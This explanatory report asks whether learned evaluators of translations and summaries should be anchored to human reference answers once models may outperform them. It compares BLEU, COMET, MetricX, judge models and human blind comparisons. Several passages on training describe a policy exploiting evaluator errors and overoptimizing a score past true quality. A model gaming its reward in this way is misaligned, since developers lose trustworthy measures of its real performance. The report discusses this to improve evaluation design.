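# Should learned evaluators be anchored to human examples when the goal is to exceed human performance?

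## Judging an output with and without a human example

Automatic evaluation uses a program instead of a person to score a machine learning system's output, such as a translation, a summary, or a piece of code. It is used mainly to save human labor. Lin's 2004 paper *ROUGE* estimated that even a simple manual evaluation of summaries at the scale of one summarization contest would take more than 3,000 hours. Programs of that period counted the words that an output shared with an answer written by a person. Most newer ones are learned evaluators, either models trained on human ratings or general language models prompted to act as judges.

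A learned evaluator can compare an output with a human-written answer or judge it against the task alone. When systems produced work clearly below the human standard, the choice depended largely on the cost of having people write the answers. The choice becomes harder once systems reach that standard, and Juraska, Domhan and colleagues (2025) note in *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* that language models already match or exceed human translators for certain languages and domains.

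Suppose a French shop sign reads *Le magasin ferme à six heures, sauf le dimanche*. A professional translator, in a hurry, writes "The shop closes at six". One translation system writes "The shop closes at six, except on Sundays", which is correct and complete. A second system makes the same omission as the professional. If each system is scored by the share of its words that also occur in the professional's version, the complete translation gets five out of eight and the incomplete one gets five out of five. Scoring against the French reverses the order, provided the evaluator detects that the shorter version omits the Sunday exception. With no human answer to check against, an evaluator that misreads the French or overrates fluent padding will give wrong scores that a system in training can learn to exploit.

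Some terms are needed before going further. The *source*, x, is the input that the output must be faithful to, here the French sentence. The *policy* is the model that produces the outputs, and that its developers may go on to train on the resulting scores. An output is y. A *reference*, r, is an example answer to the same input, here the professional's translation. An *evaluator*, M, is any procedure or model that gives an output a score or a preference. The two designs are then:

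- M(x, y, r), *reference-based evaluation*
- M(x, y), *direct evaluation*, also called reference-free evaluation

Some reference-based evaluators ignore x and only compare y with r. An evaluator that reads x, y and r is a *hybrid evaluator*. Terms vary in the literature. *Reference-free Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (Ito, van Deemter and Suzuki, 2025) calls the output a "hypothesis", and its "context" is usually the source.

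In this report, a person wrote the reference unless the text says otherwise, but practice is shifting. The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) runs the yearly contests on which much of this field depends. For its latest evaluation contest, WMT (2026) announced references made by correcting machine output or by synthetic generation, unlike in previous years. The data format that WMT (2026) published for the contest's error-detection task labels each reference as human, post-edited or automatically generated.

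### The evaluators a reader will meet

The oldest family counts word overlap. BLEU, long the standard score in machine translation, measures what share of the output's short word sequences also appear in the reference, and penalizes outputs that are too short. ROUGE, used for summaries, measures what share of the reference's word sequences appear in the output. On the shop sign, single-word ROUGE would give both systems full marks because both include every word the professional wrote, and it would give no credit for the Sunday exception. Lin acknowledged that ROUGE is crude. With "police killed the gunman" as the reference, the two-word version gives equal scores to "police kill the gunman" and "the gunman kill police", because each shares only one word pair with the reference.

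Learned metrics, of which COMET is the best known, replace the counting with a model that predicts human ratings. In *COMET*, Rei, Stewart and colleagues (2020) passed the source, the output and the reference separately through a pretrained multilingual model, which turned each into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. In one version, a small network then learned to predict the human score from the output and reference vectors, together with the products and differences between the output vector and each of the other two. The researchers left the source vector itself out of that input because early trials had shown that it added almost nothing, and they expected the most important information to come from the reference. COMET is therefore a hybrid that uses both the source and the reference, but draws more on the reference.

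A second version of COMET shows how a reference can become a ceiling. This one learned from pairs of translations, one of which people had rated above the other. Training pulled the better translation closer to the source and the reference, which the paper calls "anchors", than the worse one. To score a new output, it takes the distance d between vectors and computes

f = 2 · d(r, y) · d(x, y) / (d(r, y) + d(x, y)), and then score = 1 / (1 + f).

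If the translation y is a copy of the reference r, then d(r, y) is zero, so f is zero and the score is 1, the highest possible. No translation can score higher than a copy of the reference, however poor the reference is. (An untranslated copy of the source also scores 1, for the same reason.) The formula for the version with the small network doesn't impose this limit, though that version may have learned something close to it.

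MetricX is Google's series of learned metrics. Juraska and colleagues built MetricX-25 from Gemma 3, an open-weight language model, and trained it on human ratings that WMT gathered between 2015 and 2023. It accepts the source with or without a reference, so the same model can serve as a hybrid or a direct evaluator.

In machine translation, direct evaluation is called *quality estimation*, or QE. A common example is CometKiwi (Rei, Treviso and colleagues, 2022), which is built on COMET. It encodes the translation alongside the source and needs no human translation.

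*Judge models* are general language models prompted to score or compare outputs. *LLMs-as-Judges* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2024) lists their inputs as the item to judge, the criteria, the type of judgment and, optionally, references. A judge can grade one output at a time, choose between two or rank a list, and it can explain its judgment in words. The results of these modes can conflict. For example, a judge may give one output a 5 and another a 4, then prefer the second when comparing them directly. Even so, *Pterodactyl* (Garland, 2026) reports that reference-free QE with judge models has gained ground in recent WMT contests.

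| Evaluator | Reads the source | Reads a reference | Learned from human ratings of the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU, ROUGE | no | yes | no |
| COMET | yes | yes | yes |
| MetricX-25 | yes | optional | yes |
| CometKiwi | yes | no | yes |
| Judge model | usually | optional | not necessarily |

### Agreement with human ratings

Researchers choose between these evaluators mostly by *meta-evaluation*, which measures how well an evaluator agrees with judgments they already trust, usually human ratings. Some WMT ratings are overall scores from 0 to 100, mostly from non-experts. Others come from professional translators who mark each error, with a penalty of about one point for a minor error and five for a major one.

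Agreement between an evaluator and human raters can be measured on pairs of translations of the same source where people rated one above the other. The score is (C − D) / (C + D), where C is the number of pairs the evaluator orders the same way as people did and D is the number it misorders or ties. Perfect agreement gives 1, and random guessing gives about 0. On English-to-German pairs from 2019, Rei and colleagues reported 0.248 for BLEU and 0.427 for the ranking version of COMET. This means BLEU ordered about 62 pairs in 100 correctly and COMET about 71, a clear improvement that still left about 29 misordered or tied.

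Agreement comes at two levels, which IWSLT's *Speech Translation Metrics track*, a contest for speech translation, measures separately. The segment-level measure tests whether an evaluator can pick the best translation of a single source, and the system-level measure tests whether it ranks whole systems correctly. An evaluator that does well at one level may not do well at the other. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) reports that strong judge models came top at ranking systems, but older reference-based scores beat them on single segments. The organisers found the segment-level result surprising and did not claim to understand it fully.

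Giving an evaluator a reference can add little to its agreement with human raters. When Juraska and colleagues ran the same MetricX-25 model with and without references on 2024 data, its segment-level accuracy for Japanese to Chinese was 57.7% with them and 56.7% without. For English to Spanish, it was marginally more accurate without them. These figures are averages over translations that people have rated, so they don't show how the evaluator would score a translation better than any of those.

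### Measuring and training

An evaluator can serve as a measuring instrument or as an optimization target. When it is used for measurement, it has no part in producing the outputs it scores. Its errors do some harm, but many cancel out over a large test set, and a researcher who only wants to know which of two systems is better can tolerate a fair amount of noise.

The evaluator's role changes when its scores decide which outputs appear. The mildest case is *best-of-n selection*, which samples n outputs from the policy and keeps the one the evaluator scores highest, leaving the policy unchanged. In reinforcement learning, the evaluator scores the policy's outputs and the training procedure adjusts the policy to make high-scoring outputs more likely, often repeating this cycle many thousands of times. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way of training chatbots, the score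 comes from a "reward model" that has learned to predict human preferences. Ito and colleagues point out that a reward model is basically the same as a reference-free metric trained on human judgments.

A simple example shows why this use demands more of an evaluator. Suppose the score is M = q + e, where q is the output's true quality and e is the evaluator's error, and that q and e are independent and normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation one. For an output drawn at random, the expected error is zero. But if we draw sixteen outputs and keep the one with the highest score, its expected score is about 2.5 and its expected true quality is only about 1.25. Half of the apparent gain is error, because selection favours outputs that the evaluator overrates as much as it favours good ones.

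In this simple model, true quality still rises. It may not under reinforcement learning, which can move the policy towards kinds of output that no rater saw, where the evaluator's errors need not average out. *Overoptimization* means raising a score past the point where true quality rises with it. An evaluator used as a target therefore has to be right about the unusual outputs it scores highest, and ordinary agreement figures are a poor test of that.

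In *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025) warned that their ranking, which was based on automatic scores, might favour systems that choose among their own candidate translations with QE or with minimum Bayes risk decoding, which keeps the candidate most similar to the rest. Such systems have already selected for much the same thing that the ranking measures. WMT's organisers planned to replace the automatic ranking with the official human one.

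A new sentence from a user has no human translation to serve as a reference, so a system choosing among candidate translations must evaluate them directly or use a substitute for the reference. Training can use reference-based scores, but only on inputs for which someone has supplied an answer.

### Three meanings of anchoring

"Anchoring" an evaluator to human examples most naturally means giving it a reference when it scores. Whether to do so is the main question for anyone choosing a design, and this is the easiest kind of anchoring to change, because with MetricX-25 or a judge model it only requires leaving the reference, r, out of the input. "Anchoring" can also refer to two other ties to human work, which remain when the reference is removed.

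One way a learned metric is anchored to human work is through ratings. It is trained on outputs that people have scored, most of them within the range of ordinary human work, so it has to extrapolate above that range. The rating scales also have a maximum. Under the professional error-marking scheme, a translation with no errors gets the best possible score, so a plain, correct version and a brilliant one score the same. These limits have little to do with references. Juraska and colleagues note that the professional raters worked from the source, with no reference available, so even when MetricX-25 reads a reference, it predicts judgments that people made without one. Similarly, the versions of COMET and CometKiwi used as baselines in 2025 learned from the same data, according to Lavie and colleagues, although only COMET reads a reference.

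References can also shape an evaluator that doesn't use them when scoring. Rei, Treviso and colleagues found that including references in CometKiwi's pretraining improved its results across several language pairs. Ito and colleagues describe a cruder method, in which developers label the human reference "good" and the system's output "bad" and train on those labels. This teaches the evaluator to prefer human text to machine text, even when the machine's version was better.

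The other tie holds the policy. Developers commonly begin by training a policy to imitate human demonstrations, and only then apply reinforcement learning. During that second stage they often subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, so that the policy maximises

average M(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀),

where π is the current policy, π₀ is the starting model, KL is a standard measure of how far apart their output distributions are, and β sets the strength of the penalty. With a large β, the policy stays near the demonstrations even when the evaluator would give something unusual a higher score. The penalty protects against overoptimization, and it can hold back real improvement for the same reason.

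Suppose a team switches its training target from COMET, which uses a human reference, to CometKiwi, which doesn't, and changes nothing else. The evaluator still depends on ratings of ordinary translations, and the penalty weighted by β still discourages the policy from moving away from the demonstrations. If the translations stop improving at about the human level, the team can rule out the reference as the cause, but not the ratings or the penalty.

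## Finding out whether outputs are already better than the human examples

A reference can hold a policy back only where the policy's outputs are better than the reference. Where they are worse, moving closer to the reference usually improves them. Anyone choosing an evaluator should therefore first run a blind side-by-side comparison to find out which are better.

For each input in a sample, a rater reads the source, the policy's output and the reference, without knowing which answer is which, and picks the better one or declares a tie. The rater must be able to do the task unaided, so judging a legal translation requires a professional translator who reads both languages. The rater also needs the full document, even if the evaluator will later score single sentences. Machine translation researchers learned why these conditions matter from a well-known false result.

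### The 2018 dispute over human parity

*Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (Hassan, Aue and colleagues, 2018) reported that a Microsoft system translated as well as people did. It defined parity as no statistically significant difference between ratings of the machine's translations and ratings of human ones. Bilingual crowd workers, who scored single sentences against the Chinese, rated the system about the same as professional translators and clearly above non-professionals recruited online.

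Two other groups then re-examined the same translations. Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018), in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, asked professional translators which version conveyed the meaning better. On isolated sentences, the translators chose the machine 50% of the time and the human 41%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. On whole articles, they chose the human 52% of the time and the machine 37%. If a system translates a company's name one way in the first sentence and another way in the fourth, neither sentence looks wrong on its own, but a reader of the whole article immediately notices the inconsistency.

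*Attaining the Unattainable?* (Toral, Castilho and colleagues, 2018) found that professional translators agreed with one another more than non-experts did and separated human from machine translations more sharply. About half of the Chinese test sentences had been translated from English, and translated text tends to be simpler than original writing. On text first written in Chinese, the evidence was against parity. The paper also found important problems in the human translations, but a joint follow-up, *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human–Machine Parity in Language Translation* (Läubli, Castilho and colleagues, 2020), reported that the professional translations still contained significantly fewer errors than the machine's.

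These flaws all favoured the machine. Inexpert raters miss mistranslations that read fluently, rating sentences in isolation hides contradictions between them, and a weak reference is easier to match. Defining parity as "no significant difference" made matters worse, because differences are harder to detect when ratings are few or careless. A badly run study is therefore more likely to find parity than a good one. A team should report the size of the difference and its margin of error, and not treat the lack of a significant difference as proof of equality.

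### Translation in 2025 and 2026

The 2018 claim that machine translation had reached human parity was wrong, but by 2025 machines had outperformed the human reference in many language pairs under a much stricter test. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova et al., 2025) describes that year's round of the main translation contest. All the source texts were originals rather than translations, and raters judged each translation in the context of its document, with the video available for speech. For most language pairs, raters marked each error as minor or major and then gave the passage a score from 0 to 100. For two pairs, a formula computed the score from the marked errors. The contest evaluated the human reference, which came from professional agencies, as if it were another system.

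The organisers deliberately made the test hard. They used a model that predicts translation quality from the source alone to select the most difficult news, speech and social media documents. The English news consisted of opinion pieces, which tend to be more complex than event reports. Raters then evaluated the half of the material where the systems' translations differed most.

Human reference translations were in the winning cluster, the top group that statistical tests could separate from the rest, in only six of the 15 language pairs that had them. In the other nine, at least one system scored higher than the human reference. The references were alone in the winning cluster from English into Egyptian Arabic, Estonian, Icelandic and Japanese, and from Japanese into Chinese. From English into Korean, they shared it with two systems. Their biggest lead on the 100-point scale was from English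 into Icelandic, where the reference scored 87.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 77.6.

| Language pair | Human reference | Best system | Systems scoring above the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to Chinese | 82.1 | Algharb, 88.4 | 10 |
| English to Russian | 70.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 83.4 | 9 |
| Czech to German | 82.8 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 90.7 | 8 |
| English to Ukrainian | 87.3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 90.3 | 6 |
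| English to Serbian | 88.7 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 94.2 | 5 |
| Czech to Ukrainian | 90.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 92.9 | 4 |
| English to Czech | 84.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 88.7 | 3 |
| English to Bhojpuri | 92.6 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 94.9 | 1 |
| English to Maasai | 9.6 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 9.8 | 1 |

Some of the smaller gaps may be due to chance. The Maasai row is weak evidence about parity, since a professional translation that scores below 10 casts doubt on the ratings as well as on the translator. The systems that beat the reference weren't all giant commercial models. Algharb, the winner in Chinese, is a contestant's 14-billion-parameter adaptation of the open-weight model Qwen 3.

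The three widest gaps, in Russian, German and Chinese, also call for caution. Two raters' scores for the same passages correlated at only 0.23 in Chinese and 0.36 in Russian, and a single person rated all the German. Random disagreement largely averages out over the roughly 400 ratings each system received, but a shared preference for a certain style would not. Kocmi and colleagues acknowledge that their annotators' preferences may explain part of the result. They also point out that contest references don't get the checking that sworn or published translations do.

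A re-rating of the Serbian translations shows how much the results still depend on the rater. The official raters were paid bilingual crowd workers, and their error marks looked unreliable because they had missed non-existent words and marked correct passages as wrong. A machine translation researcher with translation experience therefore re-rated nine versions of 40 documents. Gemini scored 87.4, the human translation 86.9, and every other system lower. Anthropic's Claude 4, which had beaten the human translation in the official ranking, scored 63.2. The researcher also marked passages of exceptionally natural translation, which made up 4.2% of the words in the human version and 3.6% in Gemini's. One person's ratings of 40 documents can't settle the order, but they put only one system above the human translation, compared with five in the official ranking.

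*In the Blind* (Kanojia, Lo and colleagues, 2026) recomputed the scores from the 2026 human evaluation, and human translation from scratch came out ahead of every system. This may not mean that humans have regained the lead, because human translations were available in only six of the 16 language pairs examined, and these included Estonian, Icelandic and Japanese, where the human reference had also won in 2025. A pooled ranking therefore compares humans on one set of languages with systems on a larger set.

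The ranking can also depend on whether segments or documents are weighted equally. In the same data, machine translation corrected by a person came eighth when every segment counted equally and second when every document did. Raters saw each spoken document as one segment, while a software document could have up to 37, so averaging by document gives speech far more weight. A team should choose the unit that fits its intended use before looking at the results.

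Human raters are needed to compare outputs with references, because an automatic evaluator may be biased for or against human text, and the comparison has to uncover that bias. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) provides an example. FACET, an evaluator that searches for errors in several passes, gave corrected machine translation an average rank of 1.3 and translation from scratch 13.3, in the middle of the table, but the human raters put translation from scratch first overall. In 2025, too, the system that led nearly all the automatic rankings did less well with human raters.

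The origin of the reference matters for the same reason. WMT encouraged corrected machine translations as references for 2026, and beating one of those is different from beating a translation that a person made from the source.

### Summaries and bad references

Summarization shows most clearly that a model's output can be better than the reference simply because the reference is poor. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization* (Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues, 2024), raters judged the references in two standard news datasets to be worse than the summaries that the better models wrote. The references were poor because of how the datasets were made. One used the bullet-point highlights that a news site printed beside its articles. The other used each article's opening sentence as the summary of the rest, although an opening sentence often contains facts that appear nowhere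 else in the text. The models tested are now several generations old, so the result doesn't show what current models can do.

The researchers then paid freelance writers to summarize some of the same articles. Raters found these summaries about as good as the best model's, though individual raters leaned one way or the other. The same models had looked superhuman in the earlier comparison, which used text that nobody had written as a summary.

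Pu, Gao and Wan later reported in *Summarization is (Almost) Dead* (2023) that human evaluators preferred model summaries to human-written ones across five kinds of summarization, and that the model summaries were more factually consistent. Given the earlier history, this result shows that the models did better than the particular references used. Whether they would also do better than a careful professional depends on how good those references were.

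As a fairly cheap safeguard, a team can commission fresh answers for perhaps 50 inputs from people with enough time and clear instructions, then compare them with the old references and the policy's outputs. If the new answers beat the old references by as much as the policy's outputs do, the problem is the references. Buying better ones may then solve it, at least until the policy overtakes those as well.

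### Professional work

Translations and summaries are short compared with most paid work. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from OpenAI, extends the blind comparison to tasks that take a professional about seven hours on average. It contains 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, including nurses, lawyers, film editors and mechanical engineers. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work and supplied a finished product for each, which serves as the reference.

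The published results cover 220 of these tasks. Other experts in the same occupation read the request and any attached files, ranked the unlabelled deliverables and explained their choice. Each comparison took more than an hour. Each model made three attempts at a task and three experts graded each attempt, so each model received nine verdicts per task. The blinding was imperfect because OpenAI's models tended to use em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes referred to itself by name.

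When *GDPval* launched, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons. The update for the 2026 ICLR machine learning conference (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2026) reports about 74% for the top model, with several models above 50%.

The score counts ties as wins for the model, so a model can pass the update's 50% parity line even when experts preferred the human more often. For example, a model that wins 35% of comparisons, ties 20% and loses 45% scores 55%. At a score of 74%, the human won 26% of comparisons, so the model won more often than it lost unless ties made up 48% or more. Epoch AI, a research organisation that republishes the results, treats wins alone and wins plus ties as separate measures, and a team running its own comparison should do the same.

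Results depended heavily on file format. Claude did best on every type of deliverable except plain text, where GPT-5 led. Experts praised Claude's layout and GPT-5's accuracy. More than half of GPT-5's PDFs contained stray black squares. When a longer prompt told GPT-5 to convert its files to images and inspect them, the squares disappeared and its win rate rose by five percentage points. So part of the gap between GPT-5 and the human reference came from how it produced files. A team that only needs the text should ask raters to judge content and presentation separately.

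Models did best on tasks of under two hours and steadily worse on longer ones. The strongest models came close to parity in government, retail and wholesale trade, while in some other sectors every model had a low win rate. GPT-5 did worse when the researchers cut the prompts to 42% of their original length, so that it had to work out more of the context itself.

The experts often disagreed. Two experts grading the same output agreed 70.8% of the time, counting it as half agreement when one called a tie and the other picked a winner. When new experts reviewed cases that GPT-5 had lost, they rated the model's work as better 23% of the time. OpenAI's automatic grader, which is built on GPT-5, agreed with the experts 65.7% of the time. By this measure a grader that always answered "tie" would score at least 50%, so the grader's shortfall from the human figure is more significant than it looks.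 Patwardhan and colleagues found that agreement was highest for weak models, whose work is easy to tell from a professional's, and that the grader did worse on strong OpenAI models. Its agreement with experts on poor outputs therefore helps little in deciding whether good outputs are better than the human examples.

On another collection of paid work, most AI outputs are still worse than the human examples. The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on real freelance projects, including animation, architecture and game development, and measures how often people judge the result at least as good as the professional's. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) reported 2.5% for the best agent in October 2025. By November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra about 21%, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026). Despite this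 very fast rise, the best model's work was still worse than the professional's on nearly six projects in ten. For those projects, the policy can still improve by matching the human reference, so the argument that the reference holds it back doesn't yet apply.

### Recording the result

Whether outputs are already better than the human examples varies so much with the kind of work that one overall win rate is a poor guide to which evaluator to use. In the 2025 translation contest, the top score from English into Russian was 94.8 on fiction but 77.0 on speech. For most passages, at least one system produced a nearly perfect translation, but even the top system in a language often did not.

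Suppose a team tests 100 documents, 60 product notices and 40 contracts. The policy beats the reference on 45 notices and 10 contracts, and loses on the rest. Its win rate is 75% on notices but only 25% on contracts, so the overall rate of 55% misleadingly suggests that the outputs and references are about equally good. Even among the notices, the reference is still better in 15 cases.

The record should therefore have a row for every item, with the type of task, the source of the reference, and each rater's verdict and reason, keeping ties separate. It should also mark cases where neither answer is usable, because an output can beat a bad reference without being good. If the policy's answers vary between attempts, the team should rate several of them, as GDPval did.

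A verdict on a single item needs more than one rater. As a rough guide, suppose that there are no ties, that every item has a right answer and that raters make independent mistakes. Two raters who are each right with probability p then agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². GDPval reports 70.8% agreement, which would mean that each rater is right about 82% of the time. The majority of three such raters would be right with probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p), or about 92%, so using three raters instead of one would reduce wrong verdicts from about 18 in 100 to about eight. If raters disagree because their tastes differ, adding more raters won't resolve the disagreement, and the verdict should be recorded as "unclear".

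The comparison also needs to be repeated as the policy changes. The best result on GDPval rose from 47.6% to about 74% in less than a year, so a reference that was better than the policy's output at the start of a project may be worse by the end.

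## Scoring outputs by their closeness to a reference

The ceiling in COMET's ranking version is not peculiar to that formula. Reference-based evaluators generally use similarity to the reference as a proxy for quality, as Ito and colleagues put it, and nothing resembles a text more than the text itself. If M(y, r) measures similarity, then

M(r, r) ≥ M(y, r) for every output y.

A translation better than r therefore can't score above a copy of r. It usually scores lower, since it has to differ from r to be better.

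BLEU shows this in numbers. Its formula, as *A Study in Improving BLEU Reference Coverage with Diverse Automatic Paraphrasing* (2020) sets it out, is

BLEU = BP · exp(Σ wₙ log pₙ), with n running from 1 to 4.

Here pₙ is the share of the output's n-word sequences that also occur in the reference, and wₙ is a weight, normally 1/4. BP, the brevity penalty, is 1 if the output is longer than the reference and e^(1 − |r|/|y|) otherwise, where |r| is the length of the reference and |y| is the length of the output. For a copy of the reference, every pₙ is 1 and the penalty is e⁰ = 1, so the copy gets the maximum score of 1.

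In the shop sign example, the reference is now the hurried professional's "The shop closes at six". Ignoring the comma, the correct version, "The shop closes at six, except on Sundays", matches 5 of 8 words, 4 of 7 pairs, 3 of 6 triples and 2 of 5 four-word sequences, which gives a BLEU score of 0.52. A false version, "The shop closes at six, except on Mondays", matches the same sequences, so it also scores 0.52. Both score below the version that omits the exception.

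Researchers normally compute BLEU over a whole test set, which makes the problem less severe. Every system that doesn't copy the references loses points for harmless differences in wording. If two systems lose about the same number of points, the score can still rank the better one first. It can rank them wrongly when the better system departs further from the references.

### Paraphrased references and GPT-3 summaries

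That failure occurred in English-to-German translation. Human translators often follow the word order of the source, which makes their translations slightly unnatural. Freitag, Grangier and Caswell (2020) suspected in *BLEU might be Guilty but References are not Innocent* that such references favour systems that translate just as literally. They asked linguists to rewrite existing references as much as possible without changing the meaning. One source headline read "The Bells of St. Martin's Fall Silent as Churches in Harlem Struggle". The German reference kept that order, while one paraphrase began with the churches' problems and presented them as the reason the bells fell silent.

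Freitag and colleagues then scored three systems against both kinds of reference. The first was trained only on sentences paired with their translations. The other two also used ordinary German text. One used it to train a second model that rewrites the output to sound more natural (automatic post-editing), and the other translated it into English to make extra training pairs (back-translation).

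| System | Human rating, 0–100 | BLEU, original references | BLEU, paraphrased references |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translated pairs only | 84.5 | 39.4 | 12.5 |
| With automatic post-editing | 86.1 | 34.6 | 12.7 |
| With back-translation | 87.8 | 37.9 | 12.9 |

With the original references, BLEU gave its highest score to the system that people rated worst. With the paraphrased references, it ranked the systems in the same order as people did, but each scored only 0.2 points above the next. Broader comparisons give stronger evidence that paraphrasing helps. Across 22 systems from the 2019 WMT contest, the agreement between BLEU's ranking and the human ranking, on a scale from −1 to 1, rose from 0.72 with the original references to 0.79 with their paraphrases. For the 2018 contest, it rose from 0.75 to 0.91.

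The paraphrases were more useful as references even though raters had judged them slightly less accurate than the originals, at 81.8 against 85.3. The word sequences that matched may explain why. With the original references, the best system's most frequent four-token match was the German for ", he said.", which occurred 28 times. With the paraphrases, the top matches were names and facts such as "Wheeling, West Virginia". Adding more references did little. BLEU reached 0.75 with two ordinary translations as references and stayed there when the researchers added both sets of paraphrases.

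Paraphrasing the reference stops the score from favoring one literal style, but it doesn't correct the content. If the reference "The shop closes at six" leaves out the French source's mention of Sunday, a linguist who rewrites it without seeing the French will leave it out too.

In summarization, scores diverged more sharply from readers' preferences. *News Summarization and Evaluation in the Era of GPT-3* (Goyal, Li and Durrett, 2022) compared three systems on 100 recent articles from CNN and 100 from the BBC. GPT-3 received only an instruction to summarize the article in a set number of sentences. BRIO had learned to imitate the references in the standard news datasets, and T0 was a prompted model whose training had included those datasets. For each article, three crowd workers picked the best and worst summaries by their own taste, with ties allowed. By majority vote, GPT-3's summary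 was among the best for 58% of the CNN articles and 57% of the BBC ones. BRIO came second on CNN with 36%, and T0 came second on the BBC with 30%.

Goyal and colleagues also scored the systems on 500 older articles from each of four standard datasets. On ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words that two texts share in order, BRIO beat GPT-3 31.4 to 24.7 on CNN and 41.0 to 20.6 on XSum, the BBC dataset. Until then, researchers had considered a gap of five ROUGE points large enough to trust.

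The votes and the scores come from different articles, and all three readers agreed on GPT-3 for fewer than 30% of the articles they judged. Still, the scores suggest that ROUGE rewarded systems for imitating the references, which were often poor, as in XSum. T0 beat GPT-3 on the three datasets it had trained on and lost on Newsroom, the one it hadn't. Dropping the references would not have fixed this at the time, because none of the reference-free scores tested ranked the systems as the readers did on both CNN and BBC articles.

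Since these two studies, WMT's 2022 metrics contest has advised researchers to stop using word overlap, although *JP-TL-Bench* (2026) notes that BLEU and chrF, a score based on shared character sequences, remain in wide use. Human references have also lost their lead over machine translations. *REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) examined WMT's professional error ratings and found that a human reference ranked first in five of six language pairs in 2022 and 2023, but in none of three in 2024, when one English-to-German reference came ninth. A better system's departures from the reference are now often justified.

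### Learned metrics are less strictly bound

The formulas of most learned metrics don't guarantee that a copy of the reference r gets the highest score, so these metrics can score an output y above it if they learned to from their training data.

Training a metric on human ratings seems to make it less dependent on its reference. *Trained MT Metrics Learn to Cope with Machine-translated References* (Vamvas, Domhan and colleagues, 2023) compares two versions of Prism, a metric that uses a translation model to estimate how probable the output is as a paraphrase of the reference, and the reverse. One is the original, and the other was trained further to rank translations as human raters had. The paper tests both with human references and with machine references, which were translations from other systems in which no rater had marked an error. The machine references tended to be more literal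 than the human ones.

The trained version of Prism depended less than the original on how the reference was worded. On TED talks, the switch to machine references cut the original's segment-level agreement with raters by 19.7% and the trained version's by 5.2%. COMET lost 7.3% and chrF 33.4%. On news, the original Prism lost 4.9% and the trained version 2.3%. Because the references had no marked errors, the experiment doesn't show how such a metric treats an output that is better than its reference.

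### Having the source and relying on it

A hybrid evaluator could in principle avoid the ceiling by checking the output against the source. In *Source-Free MT Evaluation Is Not MT Evaluation*, Gain, Appicharla and Ekbal (2026) distinguish "source access", having the source as an input, from "source grounding", basing the judgment on it. They argue that only the source can establish whether a translation preserves the meaning, because a reference records one person's choices and may be more specific than the original.

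Their example is "Ravi told Mohan that his proposal had been rejected", which leaves unclear whose proposal it was. A translator may have to choose a reading if the target language has no natural way to keep the ambiguity, and may choose one even if it does. Suppose the reference makes it Mohan's proposal. A translation that keeps the ambiguity would be more faithful than the reference, but would match it less closely than a translation that repeats the unsupported choice. If the target language forces a choice, an evaluator that checks translations against the source should accept either reading.

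To find out which input dominates, Gain and colleagues took a translation y known to be good and computed three scores:

- M(x, y, r), with the correct source and reference
- M(x′, y, r), with the source of an unrelated example
- M(x, y, r′), with the reference of an unrelated example

If the evaluator relies mainly on the source, the second score, which uses the wrong source, should fall much further than the third, which uses the wrong reference. This is because y is still a correct translation of x when only the reference is wrong, whereas r is the only input that y still matches when the source is wrong.

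COMET showed the opposite result. For German-to-English translation, its mean score was 0.8898 with the correct source and reference. A wrong source reduced the mean to 0.8459, while a wrong reference reduced it to 0.4280, a loss about 10.5 times as large. The wrong reference lowered the score more than the wrong source in every German-to-English example and in 99.5% of all 6,902 examples, which came from 14 language directions.

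Gain and colleagues ran the same test on XCOMET-XXL, a larger model in the COMET family that was also trained to mark errors, and on the hybrid version of MetricX-24. MetricX predicts an error score from 0 to 25, so higher is worse.

| Metric, German to English | Correct inputs | Wrong source | Wrong reference | Ratio of damage | Ratio over all 14 directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMET | 0.890 | 0.846 | 0.428 | 10.5 | 10.4 |
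| XCOMET-XXL | 0.866 | 0.447 | 0.236 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| MetricX-24 hybrid | 3.2 | 9.7 | 16.7 | 2.1 | 1.3 |

XCOMET and MetricX clearly use the source, since a wrong source badly damages their scores. For MetricX, the relative influence of the reference and the source depends on the translation direction. The ratio of the reference's influence to the source's was 1.68 into English and 0.99 out of it, and from English to German the source mattered more than the reference. The metric may rely more on whichever text is in English, but the experiment can't confirm that because every direction tested had English on one side.

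An earlier paper, *The Inside Story* (Rei, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2023), reached a similar conclusion about COMET. It measured how well COMET's representation of each translated word matched its representations of the source and of the reference, then checked whether the poorly matched words were the ones professionals had marked as errors. Matching against the reference located errors better than matching against the source (0.679 versus 0.614, where 0.5 is chance). Using both was no better than using the reference alone.

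### Milder tests than an unrelated reference

The replacement test is strong evidence that COMET relies on the reference, but using an unrelated reference is an extreme intervention. In the data used to train these metrics, r was normally a translation of x, so a complete mismatch between y and r almost always meant that y was bad. A well-trained metric should therefore give a much lower score when the reference is unrelated. This drop also doesn't show how the score changes when y is close to r. A metric could ignore small differences from r and still give a very low score when the two texts have nothing in common.

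When a policy outperforms its references, the useful comparison is between M(x, r, r), the score of a good reference r against itself, and M(x, y⁺, r), the score of a slightly better output y⁺ against r. Gain and colleagues held the output fixed, so they did not compare two outputs.

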